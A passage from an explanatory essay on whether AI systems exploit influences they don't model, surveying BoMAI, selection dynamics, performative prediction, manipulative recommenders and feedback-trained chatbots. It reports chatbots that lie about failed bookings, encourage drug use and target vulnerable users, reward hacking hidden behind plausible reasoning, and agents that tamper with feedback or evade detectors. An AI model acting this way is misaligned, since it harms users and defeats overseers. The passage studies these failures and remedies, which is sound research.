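2. If β is small enough, it is very likely that from some episode onwards this model takes up no more space than the true one.
3. By the assumption, an accurate model that takes up no more space than the true one is benign.

The probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models therefore approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem does not give the number of episodes this takes.

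The paper looked for evidence for its assumption in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks with a public leaderboard. For each of ten tasks, it took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, and compared the width of that network's widest layer with the number of variables that describe the task. A task with 2 variables needed a width of 20, and two walking tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. The trend was uneven, since a pendulum task with 3 variables needed only 8.

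They describe this evidence as preliminary. It suggests that bigger tasks tend to need bigger networks, but the assumption is about adding an outside world to a room the agent already models. They suggest testing pairs of tasks in which one fully contains the other. The memory needed also depends on more than a task's size, because the two walking tasks have the same number of variables but one needed a network four times as wide.

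### Learning a true fact

BoMAI doesn't depend on ignorance. Cohen and colleagues remark that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists even without observing it directly. The agent could also use that knowledge. If an operator asked for a cancer treatment, left to test it and came back with the results, an agent that understood what happened in between could predict those results better. This fits the theorems about competence, because the outside affects later episodes. BoMAI eventually learns that influencing the outside cannot raise its reward in the current episode, which is true, and further evidence should confirm it. The ignorant parcel packer, by contrast, doesn't know about a link that exists, and it could discover that link in any run with a long log.

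Cohen discussed an early version of the design in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and offered prizes for the best comments. One commenter asked whether the box had to work, or whether it would be enough for the agent to believe that it did. For this kind of learner, a false belief looks fragile. If actions in the room could affect the reward through the outside world, the true world-model would not be benign. The Space Requirements Assumption would then be false, and the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

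The same reasoning applies to the warehouse, where a long log prevents restarts that would lower the score in the same run. To copy BoMAI, developers would have to change the building so that nothing the packer wrote could affect whether anyone interrupted the run.

Even then, the agent might not accept interruption. BoMAI loses its remaining reward when the door opens, so it has a reason to keep the operator inside. The computer scientist Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI would say no, because otherwise the operator would leave. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that the operator can judge without leaving the room. Dai suggested removing the incentive by having the operator give a single reward that ends the episode, and Cohen agreed that this could be done.

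### Before the guarantee takes hold

The theorem allows any finite number of dangerous episodes before the agent settles on benign models. One commenter pointed out that the original proof could then do without its special treatment of memory. Whenever a bad model leads the agent to do something harmful, the agent observes the result, and the model loses probability if its predictions were wrong. A bad model can therefore cause harm only a limited number of times. This reasoning assumes that none of the harm is irreversible. Cohen replied that he wanted the agent to reject dangerous models without ever trying plans based on them.

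Cohen has only informal arguments about the early period. The agent should soon notice that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this repeatedly. He and his co-authors expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside to form elaborate plans there. That is plausible, but the theorem does not guarantee that order. Cohen also considered leaving the mentor in charge until the danger had passed. In the original version, this would have dealt with part of the problem, but it would also have delayed the point at which the agent could predict its own actions accurately.

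Dai won the largest prize for an objection to the prior, which then penalised computing time instead of memory. An exact simulation of our physics might be so slow that it would score worse than a short program containing an intelligent alien that finds quick ways to predict the operator. After predicting well for a long time, the alien could make the agent say something that served the alien's plans in our world.

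Cohen answered that the same prediction method without the alien would be faster, and so should win. Dai replied that this version might not be shorter, because describing a being that would invent a good method could take less code than describing the method itself. When Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem, Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that such programs would dominate at some stage at about one in five, which he called very high.

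The published versions use the memory penalty instead. If the Space Requirements Assumption is true, the penalty excludes these programs once their predictions are accurate, but it does not cover the period before that.

Dai had begun by asking whether the agent's theoretical computer needed to be a quantum one, since the real world is quantum, and what would happen if it could not efficiently compute what the real world does. Cohen replied that the simulation might be very slow but would take a limited number of steps, so the true world could remain among the agent's hypotheses. He expected the agent to become useful long before it reached the true model, by using the best rough models available to it. He thought that if the penalty was too strict for that, the agent would be useless but not dangerous.

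Others doubted that anyone would want to use BoMAI. The number of plans it compares grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and one commenter was willing to bet that an equally large number of humans would be smarter. Cohen said that a practical version would use a more selective search, and that someone would have to check whether this made it unsafe. Christiano mainly objected that the agent gives answers that look good to a human but may not be good. He thought people who relied on it would fall behind others whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

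Cohen thought people could solve this by trial and error, since a bad answer from BoMAI would not be a catastrophe. They could test a proposal outside and come back better informed, or spend the next episode asking for the best argument against it. Dai objected that the agent would also choose the counter-argument for how convincing it sounded, so the operator would need a counter-argument to that one, and so on.

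Dai also worried about ideas the operator might carry out of the room. An agent rewarded for impressing its operator might come up with a harmful idea persuasive enough to spread, even though the agent gained nothing from its spread. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely without any pressure towards it, but he accepted that sealing the room could not rule out side effects, because the agent's effects outside the room are also the only reason to use it.

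## Can training produce behaviour that exploits a dependence nothing represents?

The agents discussed so far choose by prediction, even if they predict only an average score for each length of log. A habit needs no prediction. If long logs raise a parcel packer's score, selection could give it the habit of writing them.

### Fifty rounds in the warehouse

Suppose there are two kinds of packer, and neither can learn. Silent packers always write short logs and average 90 points. Logging packers always write long ones and average 95.5. Neither contains a world-model or any representation of a restart. The developers start with equal numbers of each and, after every round, copy packers in proportion to their scores. Each round multiplies the ratio of logging to silent packers by 95.5/90, or about 1.061. Logging packers make up 64% of the population after 10 rounds, 95% after 50 and 99.7% after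 100.

Restarts affect this calculation only through the two averages. The developers don't have to know about the restarts. They would see long logs becoming more common and might guess that logs help packers keep track of parcels.

If the developers instead ran the selection on a machine that nobody ever restarted, silent packers would average 100 points and logging packers 98, and the logging share would fall to 27% after 50 rounds. Selection responds to whatever causes the scores, so it can exploit a dependence only if that dependence affects the scores during training.

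### The Price equation

Biologists have a general formula for this. George Price introduced it in 1970, and *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) describes it as splitting any change in a population into natural selection and environmental change. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is a trait, θ̄ is its average in the population, and w is an individual's success in leaving copies, scaled so that the average is 1. The second term covers changes in the trait between an individual and its copies, and is zero here because our packers never change. The first term is the covariance between trait and success, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

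Let θ be 1 for a logging packer and 0 for a silent one. In the first round the average score is 92.75, so w is 1.030 for logging packers and 0.970 for silent ones. The covariance is 0.015, so the share of logging packers rises from 50% to 51.5%. The covariance would be the same if long logs helped for a different reason, because the formula has no term for the cause of success or for what any individual represents.

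The formula is true by definition, because Frank derives it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average. It therefore can't predict whether a given training run will produce a given habit, but it shows what to measure.

Frank also connects the formula to gradient descent. He rewrites the covariance as the slope of success against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. As the variants in a population get closer together, that slope becomes a gradient, and the formula describes small adjustments to a single set of parameters. Suppose a network writes a long log with probability p. Its expected score is 90 + 5.5p, so a method that estimates the gradient from real runs will push p up. If the developers instead calculated the gradient from a model of the warehouse that left out restarts, the expected score would be 100 − 2p, and training would push p down.

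### Learners made of one or two numbers

Krueger and colleagues built two very small environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which learning algorithms act on an incentive designers meant to keep hidden. In both, a learner can do better later by doing slightly worse now, although its training rewards only the present step.

One test is a prediction task in which the learner guesses two random numbers at each step, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing zero for both always gives the lowest expected error on the current step. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero on the next step. A guess just over 0.5 raises the expected error on the first number from 1 to about 1.25 and removes the next step's error on the second. The learner receives no input and consists only of its two guesses, which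 training adjusts.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current step's reward but takes a full point off the next step's. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The agent can't see its previous move. In most of the experiments, its whole policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and it learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them.

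Some experiments added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts or selects the learners while they train. In population-based training, many learners run side by side. Every T steps, the outer loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

| Learner | Outer loop | Acted on the hidden incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or REINFORCE | None | Almost never |
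| Gradient descent or REINFORCE | Population-based training | Often, with large populations and short intervals |
| REINFORCE, in the game | A second REINFORCE process | Only when T was more than 1 |
| Q-learning, in the game | None | In 10 of 30 runs, from a special starting point |

Krueger and colleagues used the same task and performance measure with and without population-based training. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. They explain that a larger population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and that running the outer loop at shorter intervals creates more chances to copy that learner.

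With the second REINFORCE process as the outer loop, cooperation emerged because that process added up rewards over the whole interval, and the effect disappeared when the interval was one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it compared learners on a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is collecting the benefit.

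They work through the start of an example with five cooperators, each earning 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original defector is now playing against its own defection and earns −0.5. After that, both would earn −0.5 for as long as they kept defecting. The cooperators would still earn 0, so copying would begin to remove the defectors.

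Q-learning picked up the same correlation without an outer loop. The agent was set to ignore future rewards and to choose at random 10% of the time, so it usually repeated its previous move. Its estimate of each move's reward therefore came mostly from steps that followed the same move. In the 10 runs where it failed to learn to defect, the estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close together and it cooperated most of the time, even when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. This happened only when they gave the agent an artificial first memory of defecting after a defection and started the game as if it had just cooperated; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

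*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, is an earlier version of the work. Its abstract says that meta-learning (using one learning process to improve another) can "create" a hidden incentive. The 2020 paper instead treats the incentive as present from the start and says that meta-learning reveals it.

These environments are tiny and their designers built in the incentive, but they are strong evidence on the narrow question of representation, because a one-number policy cannot contain a model of its past self. They are also relevant to designs that rely on a short horizon, such as BoMAI. If developers trained several short-sighted agents and kept whichever did best over a longer period, they would be adding an outer loop.

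### Circuits that used their surroundings

In some older experiments on electronic circuits, nobody planted the incentives. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that artificial evolution designed on a real chip. The chip was a grid of logic cells that software could rewire, and Thompson used a corner of 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or outside components, although each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds and the tones' periods were about 100,000 times longer.

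The population contained 50 circuits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five bursts of each tone and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the tones. It then bred the next generation, with higher-scoring circuits leaving more offspring. By about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no errors in the best circuit's output.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which of them mattered. Only 32 did, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these severely damaged performance. He suggested that they influenced neighbouring cells through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Logic diagrams leave out such effects because designers work hard to make them negligible. But selection tested circuits on the physical chip, so it could favour ones that used these effects.

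Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the 25 kHz target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, picked up by the circuit board's metal tracks, which acted as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of testing to pass for oscillation.

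Other circuits in the same laboratory depended on its equipment. One kind stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure it, because current was flowing to ground through the instrument. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have produced the radio, because its programmer must decide in advance which influences can reach the circuit. This is somewhat reassuring about software sandboxes, since a packer in a simulated warehouse can't develop an aerial. But the simulation runs on a real machine, and selection can use any existing link through that machine from the packer's actions to its score, such as the long log.

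### Forecasts that come true

A system that only makes forecasts, and scores well by being right, can still have something to exploit, because a forecast can affect the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how three economists partly answered him in the 1950s by showing that if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published.

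When a forecast affects the outcome, several different forecasts may each prove accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. Given how readers respond in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Suppose the newspaper updates its forecast only by replacing it with the frequency of runs that followed the last one. A forecast that starts at 59% will end up at 10%, while one that starts at 61% will end up at 90%, where a run is nine times as likely.

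Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine of this kind. Employees of the company that owns it argue about whether it will start to steer the world. An intern worries that it must choose among several forecasts, each of which would come true if the machine made it. A mathematician points out that its training only moves its answers closer to what people observed, and does not search for the answers that would score best. Demski did not mean any of the characters to be entirely right.

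John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would treat itself like any other object in the world and would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Demski responded with the example of someone who often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it. The forecasts make the person's behaviour a little more regular, which makes the next forecasts more accurate, until both settle into a pattern, even though neither the person nor the machine is searching for a self-fulfilling forecast.

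Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that training would favour models that found self-fulfilling forecasts if the machine's forecasts affected its training data. John_Maxwell objected that the machine could not use its next forecast as evidence, because that forecast would not yet be available to it. The objection is reasonable for a machine that deliberately looks for forecasts that will come true, but it doesn't affect Demski's example, where the pattern builds up over many rounds.

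Selecting forecasters by their scores can also favour an inaccurate forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Let the chance of heads be 60% plus one fifth of the forecast, and let the loss be the squared error. If the forecaster starts at 50% and repeatedly retrains on the results, its forecasts move to 70%, 74% and 74.8%, approaching 75%. A forecast of 75% is accurate and has an average loss of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% has a lower average loss, 0.1833, although the real chance of heads is then only 76.7%. The exaggerated forecast is slightly less accurate, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

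Suppose the coin's chance of heads would differ from 50% by μ after a neutral forecast, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The self-consistent forecast then differs from 50% by μ/(1 − ε), and the best-scoring forecast by μ/(1 − 2ε). A forecaster can reduce its loss by fitting the outcomes as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by changing them into outcomes that are easier to fit, which they call *steering*.

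The training method determines whether a forecaster steers the outcome. Retraining and ordinary gradient descent treat the collected data as fixed, so they only fit the forecast to that data. If outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecast, these methods settle on a self-consistent one, such as 75%. Other methods test slightly different published forecasts, compare the resulting losses and move in the direction of lower loss. They will drift towards 83.3% without any model of how the forecast affects the coin. Krueger and colleagues found much the same division in their tests, where population-based training exploited the effect on later data and plain gradient descent ignored it.

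### When a representation is needed

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster that knows exactly how its forecasts affect the outcome and chooses the one with the highest expected score. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this forecast almost never matches the forecaster's own beliefs. Such a forecaster could announce 83.3% the first time it saw the coin. Trial and error could reach the same forecast only after many published attempts, so representing a dependence makes the most difference where there has been no practice.

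Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range it had evolved in, but made errors outside it. When Layzell replaced an oscillator's transistors with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. Richens and Everitt's theorem would lead us to expect this, since only an agent that keeps making good decisions under new conditions must contain a causal model. If the technician retired, a packer with a fixed habit would keep writing long logs for no benefit. Further selection might remove the habit, but the packer itself would not adjust.

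A one-off event is also hard to learn from. If someone permanently shuts down a single learner, it gets no more updates. Selection across a population can still respond, because the learners that weren't shut down can still be copied. Plans with several steps are even harder to learn when the early steps bring no reward. A packer might produce long logs by chance, but it is very unlikely to produce a message that persuades the technician to change the restart policy unless it already knows a lot about people and language.

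Once a simple habit has begun to raise the score, selection can also favour representing the dependence that the habit exploits. In the discussion with John_Maxwell, Demski noted that a predictor might come to anticipate the drift towards a self-fulfilling forecast and jump ahead to the end of it. The predictor itself would then be searching for a forecast that comes true. So a model that starts training with no concept of restarts may develop one, particularly if the restart rate varies and representing it would raise the score.

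The safety argument assumed that behaviour comes from comparing predicted consequences. Habits that come from selection don't arise this way, so ignorance doesn't protect against them, though it does limit how elaborate they are likely to be.

### What selection misses

Selection can only increase a behaviour that some learner already shows. In the Price equation, the variance of logging is zero when every packer is silent, so the covariance is zero too, however useful long logs would be. A rare behaviour takes longer to spread. If only one packer in 1,000 wrote long logs at the start, long logging would need about 166 rounds, instead of 50, to reach 95% of the population. Layzell at first rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, but transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so selection had no oscillation to increase. He then rewarded any strong output, even noise, which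 got evolution started and also made the radio possible.

The benefit must also return to the learner that produced it. Suppose all the packers share one machine, and its restart rate depends on the average length of their logs. Long logs still prevent restarts, but all packers benefit equally, while each packer that writes long logs loses 2 points. Starting from equal shares, logging packers would fall to about a quarter of the population after 50 rounds, even though every packer would score more if they all wrote long logs. Krueger and colleagues produced a similar effect by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner received the benefit. Cooperation in the game fell almost to the level without an outer loop, though it still reached 20% in some cases with 10 learners and an interval of one step.

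Finally, the benefit has to be detectable despite noise in the scores. Thompson warned that noise must not swamp the small improvements on which evolution depends. The effect of noise depends on how the developers select packers. Suppose they give one logging packer and one silent packer a single run each and copy the winner, instead of copying packers in proportion to their scores. The logging packer wins only if a restart hits the silent packer and not the logging one, which happens 19% of the time. Otherwise the silent packer wins, usually by 100 to 98. Under this rule, long logs would disappear despite their higher average score. If the developers compared averages over four runs, the logging packer would win 51% of the time, and over 20 runs about 90%.

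## Does this happen in larger systems, and how can it be prevented?

The scores of recommender systems and chatbots often depend on how people react to them. If a system's output changes someone's tastes or beliefs, it also changes that person's later reactions. The user is then like the technician in the warehouse, who is outside the system but can affect its score, and the system may not represent this influence at all.

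### Recommenders that change their users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested recommenders on simulated users whose tastes could change. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle. Users chose less randomly when their tastes lay in certain regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes into those regions. Tastes changed according to a rule from economics, in which people drift towards preferring the content they expect to see.

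One recommender maximised engagement only at the next step, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over a series of recommendations. A third also used reinforcement learning, but was additionally rewarded if users would have liked the same items with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' original tastes |
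|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with extra credit | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people. It raised engagement by 31%, but users would have found the items worthless by their earlier tastes. The next-step recommender also shifted tastes, though less. The researchers note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind real recommenders have.

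*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) used a simpler recommender, which makes it easier to see what the system represents. The recommender showed 30 political articles to each of five simulated users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Its only information about a user was how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked, six numbers in all. Articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

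Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing the user 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If seeing eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to the 75% limit, showing those eight first and then 22 left-wing articles would get about 17.

The recommender learned this strategy through Q-learning. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles the user now liked more than before. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, whose clicks it could not increase this way. A simple rule that showed random articles for a while and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much reward, but repeated training runs still led to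 the polarising strategy.

Here too, all the users were simulated. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarisation effect on studies of real social media users, but greatly simplified it. Their experiment is good evidence that a learner can find such an effect when it exists, but it is little help in estimating how often commercial recommenders do so.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied language models rather than small learners in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down,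 then trained the model towards the first group and away from the second.

They tried four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits such as gambling or drug use.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful and gave better ratings later if they did it.
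- In political conversations, users liked agreement.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and leaving out the risks of harmful choices. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

At first, every user rewarded such replies, but in a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users were "gameable", meaning the model could get good ratings from them by doing harm. Notes about these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training.

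The model learned to target gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target people who liked red faster than it had learned to target the gullible. In another variant, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from their replies. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

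Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they accept that parts of their set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the training was the cause.

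### Telling a habit from a plan

The colour experiment shows the effect of selection, because the model couldn't have inferred from what it already knew that people who like red give better ratings for harmful advice. But the experiment doesn't show what the model represented afterwards. It may have had a habit of encouraging people who like red, or it may have predicted their ratings and chosen its replies accordingly.

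One way to look for this behaviour is to read the model's stated reasoning. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model without written reasoning, then gave it a private scratchpad. It almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes misreading the user's situation. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive openly, and in some it seemed to give the correct reason for treating gameable users differently. The researchers suspect that training taught it to rationalise, and they warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

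More recent work on reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, treats this as a central problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines implicit reward hacking as a case where a model writes plausible reasoning that completely hides the exploit. For example, the prompt may accidentally contain the answer, and the model uses it while appearing to work the problem out. The paper's method measures how much reasoning the model needs, since copying an answer should take less than finding it.

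A model that copies a leaked answer must carry information about that answer from its input to its output, so it at least partly represents the exploit even without mentioning it. When a task has few possible answers, a model can instead earn rewards by guessing, without correct reasoning, and this habit could develop without any representation of the scoring system. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) studies such tasks. As training went on, accuracy on the training questions increasingly exceeded accuracy on the test questions. Because the written reasoning may look sound, the paper looks for the exploit in gradients, the adjustments that training would make to the network.

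The closest counterpart to the long log is in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), which planted a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering began to exploit it sooner, but models that did not reason also ended up using the word nearly as often as they could. So the exploit didn't require written reasoning, although reasoning may have helped. We can't tell from the word's frequency whether either kind of model had come to represent the rule.

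Sometimes even the role of selection is uncertain. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. The paper suggests that rewarding only the final answer during training encourages this, but leaves a controlled training experiment to later work.

A network's internal activity could provide better evidence than its stated reasoning. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a particular fact in that activity. The model that targets people who like red must register the colour in some way to treat them differently, so finding the colour would not show whether the model predicts the user's rating. Researchers would have to find that prediction with a probe, then alter it and see whether the reply changed.

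Another test is to cut the link between the behaviour and its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this idea to define exploitation. A recommender exploits its influence if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where its choices had no effect on users' later preferences. This comparison shows whether the link shaped the behaviour during training, but it may not distinguish a habit from a plan.

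To distinguish planning from habit, researchers would have to cut the link after training and tell the system they had done so, without letting it practice under the new conditions. Suppose they post a notice in the warehouse that long logs no longer prevent restarts. A packer that writes long logs to prevent restarts should stop at once, while one that writes them out of habit will continue. Stopping is the more informative result, because a planner might also continue if it misunderstood or didn't believe the notice. Researchers could tell the chatbot that people who like red now give bad ratings to harmful advice.

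By these standards, the polarising recommender is the clearest case of a system acting on something it doesn't represent. Its table holds an estimate of future clicks for each combination of six counts and an action, with no variable for a user's opinions or for how articles change them. Carroll and colleagues' recommenders were neural networks, and their higher engagement doesn't show whether they represented their effects on users. It is also unknown whether Williams and colleagues' models predicted ratings, and whether the models that overused "absolutely" represented the reason for doing so.

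### Why ignorance and filters don't remove the reward

Removing information from a system does not stop it from exploiting a dependence it does not represent. The polarising recommender, for example, had no representation of polarisation for developers to delete.

Hiding clues about users doesn't remove the incentive either. When Williams and colleagues took away the notes about gullibility, the model used whatever other differences it could find between users. When both groups of users started with the same messages, the model also gave harmful advice to many users who did not reward it.

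Developers might instead try to catch the bad behaviour during training. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter blocked one way of avoiding bad ratings, but training still rewarded the chatbot for avoiding them. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety data did not help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

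### Moving the learner before the reward arrives

Krueger and colleagues used a method they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its influence. It worked well in their two tiny tests.

Swapping requires many copies of the environment that don't affect one another. It also requires more learners than steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to a copy before selection. In the warehouse, where a long log protects the same run, developers would have to move the packer after it wrote the log but before any restart. Swapping could not help in the therapy setting, because the user rates each reply immediately.

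Swapping also failed in Krueger and colleagues' larger simulation, in which recommending an article made users more interested in its topic. Farquhar and colleagues explain that swapping weakened the incentive but didn't remove it, because the copies grew different from each other and learners eventually returned to ones they had influenced. When they repeated the simulation, swapping slowed learning at first but later made the recommenders more accurate. The more accurate recommenders showed users the same topics more often, so users' interests ended up changing more.

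### Scoring without the unwanted path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their remedy, the path-specific objective, with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the person's position is the protected variable, an agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person would stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes in the person's position that it has no incentive to cause.

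In the recommender simulation, the protected variable was users' interests. Developers could score each recommender as if those interests had stayed fixed, changed in a typical way, or developed under random recommendations. All three versions reduced the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

The downside was small only because a simulation was available. With real users, developers would need a good model of how the users' interests would have changed otherwise. The method also removes only the incentive to change people, so the system can still change them. In this simulation, any recommendation increased the user's interest in its topic, so even random recommendations caused some change. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that such side effects will be harmless.

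### Approving an action the agent did not take

A third remedy is for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses the rating only to adjust the rated action.

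Suppose the supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent is always rated on the action it has just taken, tampering is rated 10 and honest work 1. Now suppose the agent draws the action it takes and the action to be rated separately, and the action it takes is tampering half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to every rating, whichever action is being rated. Honest work averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favours honest work.

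In general, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true rating, c the distortion and π(k) the probability of choosing k. For a learner that follows the gradient, the average update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The right-hand side separates c from k because c depends on the agent's action, which it drew independently. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. The distortion therefore cancels out on average.

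Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
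| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for a policy-gradient learner. With Q-learning, asking about a separate action cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, since these agents maximised only the next rating and gained nothing by creating later chances to tamper. The detector worked well until an agent trained against it. That agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

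Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term effects without seeing them happen. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, and human supervisors would be less reliable. The proof also assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions by the same amount. A chatbot that persuades someone that gambling is harmless raises that person's rating of pro-gambling advice more than their rating of other advice, so the distortion would not cancel out. The person also has to read a reply to rate it, and reading it may be enough to persuade them.

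*MONA* adds an overseer's approval to the immediate reward. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action has improved the agent's prospects, so training doesn't reward a long strategy whose purpose the overseer can't see. The method doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, which *MONA* treats as the easier problem to deal with. But in the therapy setting, one harmful reply was enough to get a good rating, so an agent that looked only one step ahead could still learn to give it.

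## What could an AI do if it knew nothing about people?

The therapy chatbot already knew how people talk and what they like to hear, which gave it a head start in learning to encourage gamblers. An AI that had never read about people would lack this head start. It would also know nothing about technicians or off switches unless it worked them out for itself. The safety argument assumes that such an AI could still be useful, but researchers disagree about how useful.

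### From board games to engineering

Game-playing programs come closest to knowing nothing about the outside world. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. It improved by playing against itself until it beat the strongest existing programs. It observes board positions and acts by making legal moves.

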